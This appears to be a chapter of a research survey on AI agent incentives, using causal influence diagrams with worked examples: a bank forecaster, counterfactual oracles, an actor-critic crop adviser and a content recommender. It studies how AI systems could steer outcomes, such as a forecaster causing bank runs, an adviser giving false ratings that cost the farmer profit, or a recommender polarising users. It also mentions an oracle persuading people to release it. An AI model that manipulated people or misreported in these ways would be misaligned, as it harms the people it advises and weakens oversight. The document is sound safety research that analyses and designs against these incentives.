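Another criterion also needs only the diagram. The modeller first deletes any information link that cannot help the agent decide. The diagram then allows an intervention incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility. H meets this criterion because of the path H → Y → R.

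The path may pass through the agent's decision. Suppose the farmer's forecaster relies on an instrument that is right on 90 per cent of days. Repairing the instrument would raise the forecaster's score from 0.9 to 1, so the forecaster has an intervention incentive on the instrument. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call this kind of incentive indirect, because the benefit comes from better information.

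The same forecaster also has an intervention incentive on the weather. If it could make every day dry, it could forecast "dry" every day and never be wrong, but it has no way to do this. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They conclude that the definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy, and propose a replacement that counts only influence the agent actually has.

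In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues call the replacement an instrumental control incentive and keep the traditional name, value of control, for the older idea. The new definition uses a nested counterfactual, U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>, which is the utility the agent would get if X behaved as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> differs from ordinary expected utility for some alternative d.

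For the bank without the guarantee, the best forecast is "fail", which has an expected score of 0.9. Suppose the forecaster's score still counts the forecast as "fail", but the depositors behave as if they had read "survive". A run then happens only 30 per cent of the time, and the expected score falls to 0.3. Because the two scores differ, the forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on what the depositors do.

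The matching criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The bank has such a path, A → H → Y → R. The table compares the two definitions, with the faulty instrument in the farmer's case.

| Variable | Intervention incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | Yes, because fixing it would make it predictable | No, because the forecast does not affect it |
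| The forecaster's instrument | Yes, because repairing it would improve the forecasts | No, because the forecast does not affect it |
| The farmer's action | No, because it does not affect the score | No, for the same reason |
| The depositors' action | Yes | Yes |

The farmer sows because of the forecast, but this is only a side effect for the forecaster, and the newer definition excludes side effects.

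Under both criteria, a path shows only that some choice of probabilities would produce the incentive. If the bank's depositors were equally likely to run after either forecast, the forecaster would have no instrumental control incentive on H, even if the modeller had drawn an arrow from A to H. Everitt and colleagues also note that the criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The criteria cover a single decision, so applying them to the bank means treating the depositors' rule as fixed.

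The definition also does not specify in which direction an agent would push. With the guarantee in place, "survive" earns 0.7. If the depositors behaved as though they had read "fail", they would run only 20 per cent of the time, and a recorded forecast of "survive" would earn 0.8. The incentive remains, although the forecaster's best forecast now influences the depositors in a way that lowers its score.

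### The counterfactual oracle

One way to remove the incentive is to break the path from the forecast to the score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle, which does this. Their main worry was that a very capable oracle might phrase its answers to persuade people to release it, but the design also deals with self-fulfilling prophecies.

After each question, a random device selects one of two modes. In read mode, people see the answer and the oracle receives a reward of 0, however accurate the answer was. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event and write the reward as

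R = I<sub>E</sub> S(F, o)

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a scoring rule. If the answers are numbers, S should be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best on average by reporting the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. Because only unread answers earn anything, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

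In the bank's case, suppose the chance of a run is 40 per cent when depositors see no forecast, and that the device erases one forecast in a hundred. "Survive" then scores 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 on average and "fail" scores 0.004, so the oracle forecasts "survive". If the chance of a run without a forecast were 60 per cent, it would forecast "fail". How depositors react to published forecasts doesn't affect either calculation.

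Nothing affects the reward in read mode, and the answer does not affect the depositors in reward mode. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who named the two modes, describe the result as an oracle that lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to. Under the newer definition, the oracle has no instrumental control incentive in either mode, because such an incentive also requires that ability.

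A modeller who draws both modes in one diagram, with the random device as an extra variable, will still find the path A → H → Y → R. The graph criterion then allows an incentive that the oracle does not have, because either the first or the last link of the path is broken in each mode. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, avoid this with a twin network, which contains an actual copy of the world, where people read the answer, and a counterfactual copy, where nobody does. The score depends on the answer and the counterfactual copy, so no path leads from the actual depositors to the score.

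The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its forecasts can still make one more likely. For example, if the chance of a run without a forecast is 60 per cent, the oracle forecasts "fail", and publishing that forecast could raise the chance to 90 per cent.

With the guarantee, the same honesty helps the bank. A forecaster scored after publication predicts that the bank will survive, because a warning would trigger the guarantee and probably prove false. The bank then fails 30 per cent of the time. The counterfactual oracle predicts failure, which triggers the guarantee, and the bank fails only 20 per cent of the time. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent what they predict.

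### The limits of unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned between 0 and 25. If the prediction was public, a company earned 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that usually earned 6 would earn 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody saw its prediction. Its error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was still predicting what companies would have earned if nobody had seen the prediction.

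Someone also has to be able to check the answer in reward mode. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment when they do not see the answer.

Another problem arises if people consult a second oracle when they can't see the first one's answer. Suppose depositors who find no forecast read the website of a rival that always predicts "fail". If they react to it as they would to the original forecaster, the chance of a run in reward mode becomes 90 per cent. The counterfactual oracle then also predicts "fail", and so passes on the rival's influence.

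Holtman's variant never hides an answer from real people. The oracle learns a model of the world from its records, uses the model to simulate a world in which people always see a blank screen, and picks the answer that would be most accurate there. Then it displays that answer in the real world. Blank screens never appear in its records, so it has to extrapolate. Holtman suggests using records of times when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the erasures directly show what happens when people see no answer, but this requires sometimes withholding one.

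Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which always publishes its answer but can choose only from a short list of safe ones. The bank's forecaster already has just two possible answers, but one of them can still cause a run. For low-bandwidth oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not it is published. The bank question fails this condition when the chance of a run without a forecast is 40 per cent, because the best answer is "survive" if nobody reads it and "fail" if it is published. At 60 per cent, the best answer is "fail" in both cases, so the question meets the condition, but publishing that answer still makes a run much more likely.

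### Dependence without steering

Suppose depositors become more nervous, and the chance of a run when no forecast is published rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The counterfactual oracle changes its answer from "survive" to "fail". So an experimenter who retrains it under both conditions will find an arrow from H̃ to Ã, as they would with the forecaster scored after publication.

The arrow remains because the same rule, H̃, governs both copies of the depositors' action in the twin network. Changing the rule changes what depositors do when they haven't read the forecast, which is what the oracle has to predict. The forecast cannot affect those depositors. An arrow from the person's mechanism to the predictor's can therefore come from forecasting alone. Establishing an incentive to steer also requires the path from the forecast through the person to the score.

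*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar example in which no human responds. A system answers questions about the wind using a report from a measuring device. If the device starts measuring wind differently, a capable system stops relying on the report and answers from the remaining measurements or from how common wind is. Its answers depend on how the device works, but they do not change the wind.

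### Performative prediction

Most forecasters have neither a reward mode nor a simulated blank screen. They publish forecasts, record what happens and retrain on the results. Machine-learning researchers call this setting performative prediction because the predictions change the outcomes. They distinguish a performatively stable predictor, which scores best when the outcomes its predictions produce are held fixed, from a performatively optimal one, which scores best when each predictor is scored on the outcomes its own predictions produce.

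Both forecasts about the bank are stable, because the bank usually survives when the forecaster publishes "survive" and usually fails when it publishes "fail". Without the guarantee, only "fail" is optimal, because it scores 0.9 and "survive" scores 0.7.

Suppose the forecaster begins with records from before it published anything, when runs happened 40 per cent of the time. Each week, it publishes whichever outcome was more common in its latest records. It starts with "survive", and the bank then survives 70 per cent of the time, so the forecaster never changes its answer. If runs had originally happened 60 per cent of the time, it would have started with "fail" and stayed there. It doesn't choose a forecast for its effects in either case. A forecaster that occasionally tried the other answer and learned from the resulting scores would find that "fail" scores higher.

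In the example of the fictional companies, profits can drift far even when the forecaster isn't trying to influence them. If a forecaster keeps predicting last period's profit, its first prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a prediction of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the figures approach 10.5. A prediction of 10.5 is exactly right, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle would still predict 6.

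Everitt, Kumar and colleagues make a related point about supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. If the system's answers did not affect those examples, it continues after release to act as if its answers have no effect, even if they do. If the examples record what happened after people acted on its predictions, it can have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer therefore needs to know where the training data came from and whether the training method rewards the forecaster for its influence.

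The next table compares three forecasters for the same bank. The first maximises its score after publication, the second is a counterfactual oracle, and the third starts with "survive" and then repeats the most common outcome in its latest records. Each change applies separately, without the guarantee.

| Change in the chance of a run | Scored after publication | Counterfactual oracle | Retrained on its latest records |
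|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Fail" | "Survive" | "Survive" |
| After "fail", from 90% to 20% | Switches to "survive" | No change | No change |
| After "survive", from 30% to 5% | Switches to "survive" | No change | No change |
| After "survive", from 30% to 60% | No change | No change | Switches to "fail" |
| With no forecast, from 40% to 60% | No change | Switches to "fail" | No change |

All three depend on the depositors' rule, so each has an arrow from H̃ to Ã. But only the first responds to what would happen if it published a different forecast. To test for steering, an experimenter should therefore change only how people would react to that different forecast.

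### What an adaptive forecaster must have learned

A forecaster seems to need some knowledge of how the world works to adapt correctly to every such change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version for causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

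Their theorem considers local interventions, which change a variable's value without taking any other variable into account. Two examples are forcing the bank to fail and swapping failure with survival. A mixture applies several local interventions with chosen probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all models that meet their assumptions, knowing the agent's best policy under every mixture is enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility.

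The counterfactual oracle shows how the reconstruction works. It predicts "survive" because the bank has a 40 per cent chance of failing if no one reads the prediction. The experimenter announces that, in reward mode, the bank will be left alone with probability q and forced to fail otherwise. The chance of survival is now 0.6q, which drops below 1/2 when q drops below 5/6, and the oracle then switches to "fail". The experimenter can work out from the switching point alone that the original chance of survival was 1/2 ÷ 5/6, or 60 per cent.

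If the agent's policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small losses its error grows in proportion to the loss. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes. Their proof that such a model is necessary assumes that the best policy changes under at least some conditions and that the task is unmediated, meaning the decision does not affect the utility through any other variable.

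The farmer's forecaster meets the second condition because its forecast affects its score only directly. The counterfactual oracle also meets it when drawn as a twin network. The theorem shows that the oracle's policies reveal how depositors behave when they see no forecast, though the policies need not reveal how depositors react to one. The theorem does not cover the bank's forecaster when it is scored after publication, because its forecast then affects its score through the depositors.

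*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which the agent's actions affect its environment. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an algorithm that queries an agent's best policies. Its required inputs include the full utility function, the variables next to the decision and the arrows among them, and the probabilities of every chance variable that the decision directly affects. From these inputs and the queries, the algorithm reconstructs the rest of the model.

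In the bank example, the forecast directly affects one variable, the depositors' action. The workshop algorithm would therefore have to start with the depositors' reactions to each forecast, and these reactions determine whether the forecaster can steer the depositors. Given the reactions, the algorithm could recover how a run affects whether the bank fails.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the forecasts alone would not supply this information. Let f be the chance of a run after "fail" and s the chance after "survive". A mixture of local interventions on the depositors or the bank changes the chances of failure to a + bf and a + bs, with the same a and b for both forecasts. "Fail" is then the better forecast when a + bf is greater than 1 − (a + bs), or

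2a + b(f + s) > 1

The forecaster's answers depend only on the sum of f and s. In the original example, f is 90 per cent and s is 30 per cent, so the sum is 120 per cent. If depositors ran 60 per cent of the time whatever the forecast, the sum would be the same. The forecaster would give the same answers as in the original example under every local intervention, even though its forecasts would have no effect on depositors.

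To separate the two cases, the experimenter has to change the reaction to one forecast but not the other, which a mechanism intervention can do. Suppose the experimenter gradually lowers the chance of a run after "fail". In the original example, the forecaster switches to "survive" when that chance falls below 70 per cent, so s is 30 per cent. If depositors originally ignored the forecasts, the forecaster switches when it falls below 40 per cent, so s is 60 per cent. Since the earlier experiments gave the sum, the experimenter can then work out f.

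Ceriscioli and Mohan's method can also handle several agents, but it treats all decisions except one as following fixed rules. A single adaptive agent can then reveal enough about the environment to work out good policies for the others. This suits a forecaster facing depositors with settled habits, but is less suited to depositors who also adapt during the experiment.

The claim that an agent "must have learned" a causal model also needs qualifying for systems that adapt by retraining. The theorems show that the agent's policies across all the changed conditions contain the causal information. If engineers retrain the bank's forecaster on new data after each change, some of that information may come from the new data, so the theorems do not show that the old weights already contained it. They apply more directly to a system that adapts from a description of the change, without retraining.

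A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), distinguishes an agent that handles many goals in one environment from an agent that handles changes to the environment. Only the second needs to model how variables at the same moment affect one another. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from an agent's average performance instead of its worst case, but finds that counterfactual knowledge can't be obtained without further assumptions. This limit matters little for a counterfactual oracle that trains on erasures. Despite its name, the oracle only has to predict how often banks fail when nobody reads the forecast. It doesn't have to determine whether a particular bank that failed after a published forecast would have survived if the forecast had not been published.

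These theorems concern what an agent knows, and an agent with any objective could know how depositors react. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) proposes studying the causal beliefs of imperfect agents too, including which parts of their environment they consider safe to manipulate. Such a method could show whether a forecaster has learned that its forecasts cause bank runs, before anyone sees it act on that knowledge.

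## An adviser that rates options and a person who picks the best-rated

The bank's forecaster predicts a single event, but many advisers estimate how each of several options would turn out and leave the choice to a person. For example, a program might estimate the profit from each of two crops, and a farmer might plant the one with the higher estimate. Together they choose the crop, with the program doing all the forecasting and the farmer all the planting.

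The closest published model of such a pair is the actor-critic example that Kenton and colleagues take from reinforcement learning. Actor-critic algorithms have two software parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that follows those estimates. This section extends the example by treating the critic as an adviser and the actor as a farmer who always follows its advice. The crops and most of the numbers below are not from the paper.

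### The actor and the critic

The letter A now stands for an action, not a forecast.

| Variable | In the actor-critic example | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the critic's ratings, one for each action | the expected profit from barley and from maize |
| A | the actor's action | the crop the farmer plants |
| S | the state that results | the field at harvest |
| R | the reward | the profit |
| Y | Q(A), the rating of the chosen action | the rating of the planted crop |
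| W | −(R − Y)², the critic's score for accuracy | the adviser's score |

The actor's utility is Y and the critic's is W. Y also has an arrow into W, although Everitt and colleagues' definition doesn't let utilities have outgoing arrows. The actor is like a farmer whose manager checks only that the farmer planted the top-rated crop.

The actor's decision rule adapts to the critic's. The actor does not read the ratings before each choice, so the graph has no arrow from Q to A.

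Suppose barley always earns 1 and maize always earns 0. The critic rates them 1 and 0, and the actor plants barley. Then prices change so that barley earns 0 and maize earns 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the ratings stay at 1 and 0 and the actor keeps planting barley. The actor earns no profit, but its utility is still 1. If the experimenter retrains the critic on records that cover both crops, the ratings become 0 and 1 and the actor switches to maize.

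The actor responds to profits only through the critic. The mechanised graph has arrows from R̃ to Q̃ and from Q̃ to Ã, but none from R̃ to Ã. Kenton and colleagues likewise note that the state affects the critic's rule but has no direct effect on the actor's. They discuss only a few of the arrows, but the s-reachability test gives the full list.

| Mechanism | Arrow into the critic's rule, Q̃ | Arrow into the actor's rule, Ã |
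|---|---|---|
| W̃, the scoring formula | Terminal | None |
| Ỹ, how the chosen action gets its rating | Not terminal | Terminal |
| R̃, how the state determines the reward | Not terminal | None |
| S̃, how the action determines the state | Not terminal | None |
| The other component's rule | Not terminal | Not terminal |

No chain of terminal edges connects the critic to the actor, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. The critic has decision Q and utility W, and the actor has decision A and utility Y. Profit is a chance variable, so neither agent pursues it for its own sake.

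### Christiano's objection

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this kind of system in 2019 to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. Since the actor only follows ratings, a modeller could reasonably draw A as a chance variable and the critic as the only agent. The only directed path from Q to W is then Q → Y → W. The critic can have an instrumental control incentive only on variables along that path, which includes neither S nor R. This implies that the system is not trying to influence the field or the profit, although it clearly is, since it switches to maize whenever maize becomes profitable.

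Kenton and colleagues reply that the drawing is wrong. Their algorithms would find the arrows into Ã and label A as a decision, which gives the graph with two agents.

The corrected graph still doesn't show who is trying to influence the profit, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers one agent making one decision. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that its graphical criterion, if applied anyway, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate the state. The actor affects the field, but its utility doesn't depend on the field. The critic's utility depends on the profit, but in this graph its ratings don't affect the profit.

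Kenton and colleagues conclude that someone needs to develop an incentive concept for several agents, and that it should capture the joint influence of A and Q. Hammond and colleagues also call developing one an important next step, and suggest asking whether a given agent has an incentive on a given variable in any rational outcome of the game. That question would still miss the influence on profit here, because it is about one agent at a time and the answer is no for both.

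### The merged graph

Kenton and colleagues also give a simpler diagram, which they consider equally accurate. It omits Q, Y and W, leaving A → S → R, with A as the decision and R as the utility of a single agent. Both S and R are on the path from the decision to the utility, so the analysis gives the expected incentives.

Profit becomes a utility in the merged graph because merging changes the experiment. In the detailed graph, an experimenter testing whether Ã responds to R̃ has to hold Q̃ fixed, and sees no response. The merged graph has no Q̃ to hold fixed, so when prices change, the critic adapts unobserved and the actor switches crops. This gives an arrow from R̃ to Ã, which is terminal because nothing in the merged graph depends on R.

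Profit thus becomes an objective only when the critic and the actor are coupled, because it is the utility of the merged agent but not of either one alone.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the merged graph is a legitimate description of the system, which Kenton and colleagues did not do. The proof uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. The modeller first specifies how variables and interventions in the detailed model translate into the simple one. The simple model is valid if both models give the same probabilities for the translated variables after every translatable intervention. A valid simple model is a strong abstraction if every intervention on its mechanisms has a counterpart in the detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the merged actor-critic graph is a strong abstraction and that its decision is always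 a best response for an agent whose utility is the reward.

They also prove that a merged decision is not a non-trivial agent if the rules of all the merged components are fixed whatever happens elsewhere. This result assumes that the abstraction is strong and keeps different inputs to the decision distinct. An adviser with fixed weights and a farmer who plants the top-rated crop purely out of habit would therefore not form a new agent together.

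When the components do adapt, merging them may or may not give a useful model. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much pollution to allow. They treated each country as one agent and predicted how pollution would change if citizens' preferences changed. Compared with predicting no change, the error was 88.6 per cent lower with median voting, but 9.3 per cent higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. An experimenter could test an adviser and a farmer in the same way, by varying the profits and checking how well treating the two as a single profit-maximiser predicts what the farmer plants.

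In an online critique of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roman Leventov also prefers a model with one agent. His model, based on a version of the algorithm in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, still treats the action as a decision but makes the critic part of the mechanism that determines it. This suits a program whose two parts train together, as in a textbook actor-critic. It suits a farmer with a separate adviser less well, because an experimenter who treats the adviser as part of the farmer's rule can no longer hold the adviser fixed to see whether the farmer responds directly to profit.

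Another approach is to model the adviser and the farmer separately and then join the models. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) define causal decision models that can have open inputs and show how to compose them. An open input is a variable whose probabilities the modeller has not yet specified. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, which are linked by savings. The modeller can solve the second period first and use the result to solve the first.

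Benthall and Lujan give definitions only for a single agent and leave systems of several agents to future work. The consumer benefits from spending in both periods, so solving the problem backwards gives the best plan overall. But the adviser and the farmer have different utilities, so a modeller who works out how the farmer responds to ratings, and then finds the ratings that maximise the adviser's score, may end up with false ratings.

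### Whether the pair maximises profit

Suppose barley always earns 0.2, while maize earns 1 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, so maize earns 0.5 on average and is the better crop.

If the adviser honestly rates barley at 0.2 and maize at 0.5, the farmer plants maize. The profit then always differs from the rating by 0.5, so W is −0.25. If the adviser rates maize at 0.1, the farmer plants barley, the profit is exactly 0.2 and W is 0. The adviser isn't penalized for the false rating, because W depends only on the rating of the planted crop. The farmer, however, earns 0.3 less a year on average.

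Forcing the adviser to rate maize honestly would not solve the problem. The adviser could rate barley just above 0.5, and the farmer would plant it. The rating would be wrong by about 0.3, for a score of about −0.09, which is still better than −0.25.

Whether this can happen in Kenton and colleagues' model depends on the missing arrow from Q to A. A best response takes the other agent's rule as given. If the actor's rule is to plant maize, the critic's best rating for maize is 0.5, and changing the ratings would not change what the actor plants. Planting maize with honest ratings is therefore an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues note of another example that their assumptions rule out agents that choose a decision rule for its effect on another agent's rule.

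But planting barley is an equilibrium too. If the critic rates barley at 0.2 and maize at 0.1, the actor has no reason to switch, and the critic already has a perfect score. Both equilibria satisfy the equations, although one is more profitable.

The same problem can arise without risk. In the earlier example, prices changed so that barley earned 0 and maize earned 1. A critic that learns only from planted crops would lower its rating of barley to 0 and leave its rating of maize at 0. An actor that breaks ties in favour of barley would then never discover that maize had become profitable. The pair maximises profit only if something keeps the ratings of unplanted crops accurate, such as an actor that sometimes plants them.

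If the farmer reads the ratings each spring, the diagram needs an arrow from Q to A. The obedient farmer plants the top-rated crop whatever the ratings are. Assumption 2 requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the adviser gives the ratings that score best given this response. Only barley allows a perfect score, so the farmer plants barley in every such equilibrium.

The new arrow also creates the path Q → A → S → R → W. Even if a modeller wrongly draws the farmer as a chance variable, the graph now allows an instrumental control incentive on the field and the profit. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't apply in its original form to a person who reads the ratings. But the adviser's incentive is to make the profit predictable rather than high. As with the bank's forecaster, whether the adviser acts on that incentive depends on whether its training method rewards it for its influence.

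If the adviser steers the farmer in this way, the pair has no objective that can be expressed in terms of profit. Suppose the farmer has to choose between the maize gamble, which is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, and a crop that always earns 0. The adviser steers the farmer to the crop that earns 0 because its profit is predictable, and would do the same if that crop always earned 1. If the pair were a single agent, choosing the certain 0 would mean that it values 0 at least as much as 1, and choosing the certain 1 would mean the reverse. It would then have to value 0 and 1 equally, which would give it no reason to choose either crop. The behaviour makes sense only when the model includes the adviser's score, so the objective lies in the adviser.

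An experimenter could find out which kind of pair they have by changing the profits so that maize always earns 0.1 and barley earns 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A pair that maximises profit would plant barley, which earns 0.2 on average, while a pair with a steering adviser would plant maize.

This assumes that the farmer cares about the rating. If the farmer's utility is instead the profit, a terminal edge runs from R̃ to Ã even in the detailed graph, and the objective is the human's. A farmer who also understood the adviser's score would be suspicious of a low rating for maize.

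### Scoring advice that people follow

Researchers have studied the same problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast the outcome of each option, and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. Only the forecasts for that option are scored, because nobody observes how the other options would have turned out.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit from misreporting. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast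 for wind has not changed. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company ends up with the option the expert considers worse.

Chen and colleagues propose that the decision maker choose at random, giving every option at least a small chance of being taken, and divide the expert's score by the probability of the option taken. They prove that, in a decision market, honesty about every option can be the uniquely best strategy only if every option has some chance of being taken. With a single expert, there are rare exceptions.

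Suppose the farmer plants the top-rated crop nine years in ten and the other crop one year in ten, and the adviser's score for each crop is divided by the chance that the crop was planted. On average, the adviser's score is then the same as if the farmer grew both crops every year and scored both ratings. Honest ratings score −0.25 on average, while rating maize at 0.1 scores −0.41. However, planting barley one year in ten lowers the farmer's average profit from 0.5 to 0.47.

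The farmer would lose less with a smaller chance of planting the lower-rated crop, but the score in the rare years when it is planted would need a larger multiplier. The farmer also has to actually plant that crop in those years, even though doing so looks like a mistake every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, instead consider a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They show that a score for accuracy alone can favour a bad option whose outcome is certain over the best option if its outcome is hard to predict. Their solution is to give or sell the adviser shares in the result. When the expected profits are positive, one such rule pays, up to a constant,

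mR − m²/2

where m is the adviser's estimate of the profit from the recommended crop. It is as if the adviser bought m shares, each paying R, for a total price of m²/2. If the crop's true average profit is μ, the best estimate is m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. This grows with μ, so the adviser does best by recommending the most profitable crop and estimating its profit honestly.

Adding R² to the critic's score, −(R − m)², gives 2mR − m², which is twice the new score. When the adviser's estimate is honest, the average squared-error penalty equals the variance of the profit, which measures how unpredictable the profit is. The average of R² is that variance plus μ², so adding R² cancels the penalty and leaves μ², which rewards a higher average profit.

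The table gives the adviser's average score under each rule.

| How the adviser earns its score | Honest ratings, so maize is top-rated | Maize rated at 0.1, so barley is top-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the planted crop | −0.25 | 0 |
| Accuracy, with random planting and scaled scores | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Shares in the profit | 0.125 | 0.02 |

Shares remove the need for random planting, but the farmer learns less from the adviser. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly encourage an adviser to report honestly only one thing about the outcome, the expected utility of the recommended option. A farmer who also wanted to know the chance of earning nothing from maize could not reward the adviser for that estimate without distorting the recommendation. With several advisers, the rule must in general not let any of them profit from a bad harvest.

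Paying the adviser in shares also changes its objective. It now earns more when the farm does, so it has a reason to raise profits, not just predict them. This helps the farmer if the farmer wants profit. But the adviser also has a reason to recommend profitable crops that exhaust the soil, even if the farmer cares about the soil.

Other remedies use evidence about the options that the decision maker did not choose. In the maize example, the farmer can see whether the summer was wet whichever crop they planted, so they can score both ratings every year. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) considers outcomes that, like the weather, do not depend on the action. It shows that an adviser can then do best by recommending faithfully if its score is the value of the recommended action given the observed outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes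 forecasts of observable stand-ins for each option's consequences. For example, an adviser could forecast yields on small trial plots of both crops, although those yields would have to predict yields in the main field well.

*Joint Scoring Rules* describes a setup in which two or more predictors compete for scores that sum to zero. An unpredictable harvest makes every predictor less accurate, so none gains an advantage merely by steering the farmer to a predictable crop. In one version, the decision maker picks a predictor at random and always takes the action that looks best according to its predictions.

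## A recommender that optimises a model of its user

The crop adviser changed what the farmer planted but not what the farmer wanted, whereas a content recommender can change both what its user does and what the user wants. The user acts on its recommendations by clicking, but the posts can also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The user is therefore both the executor and part of what the recommendations change.

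### Predicting clicks from original opinions

Everitt and colleagues analyse such a recommender in *Agent Incentives*. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising posts that make users click more predictably. If the recommender's utility is the number of actual clicks, a path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the utility. The recommender can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, by the path criterion. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

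Their proposed redesign rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| H<sub>1</sub> | the user's original opinions | nothing else in the model |
| M | the model of those opinions | H<sub>1</sub> |
| D | the posts the recommender shows | M |
| H<sub>2</sub> | the user's opinions after seeing the posts | H<sub>1</sub> and D |
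| U | predicted clicks, the recommender's utility | D and M |

No path now leads from D through H<sub>2</sub> to U, so the graph shows no incentive to shift the user's opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to show posts the user would like, because D affects U directly.

Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the predictions must be about what the original user would click on, leaving out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. But the graph looks the same whether or not the engineers train the model this way.

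### How past behaviour brings the influence back

Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often fit such models to records of past behaviour, so the predictions depend on how posts change people. The following numbers illustrate their argument but are not from the paper.

Suppose users start with moderate opinions and click on 40 per cent of moderate posts and 20 per cent of extreme ones. After a run of extreme posts, two-thirds of users develop a taste for them and click on 80 per cent, while the rest still click on 20 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. A model is fitted to records of people who have seen many posts of one kind. It predicts 0.6 clicks for an extreme post and 0.4 for a moderate one, so the recommender shows extreme posts.

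Then a news-literacy campaign makes people harder to sway, so only one user in six develops the taste, and the average for extreme posts falls to 0.3. After the engineers refit the user model and retrain the recommender, it shows moderate posts.

| How engineers build the user model | Extreme post, before the campaign | Extreme post, after the campaign | Moderate post | What the recommender shows |
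|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past behaviour | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Extreme posts, then moderate ones |
| Limited to original opinions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Moderate posts throughout |

The campaign changed only H̃<sub>2</sub>, which sets how opinions respond to posts. With the fitted model, this changed Ũ, which sets how predicted clicks depend on the posts and the original opinions. The new Ũ changed the recommender's policy, so the mechanised graph has the path H̃<sub>2</sub> → Ũ → D̃. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on the user, because the recommender adapts to how its posts change people.

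The ordinary graph doesn't show this influence because the arrow from D to U stands for a longer chain. In the records, extreme posts changed people's opinions, and the changed opinions led to clicks. The fitted model combines both steps into a single prediction. The current user's new opinions don't affect the recommender's score, but the score includes the average effect of extreme posts on earlier users.

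The recommender with the fitted model passes the test for steering that the bank's counterfactual oracle failed, because it responds to a change in how people react to its posts.

### When the graph is reliable

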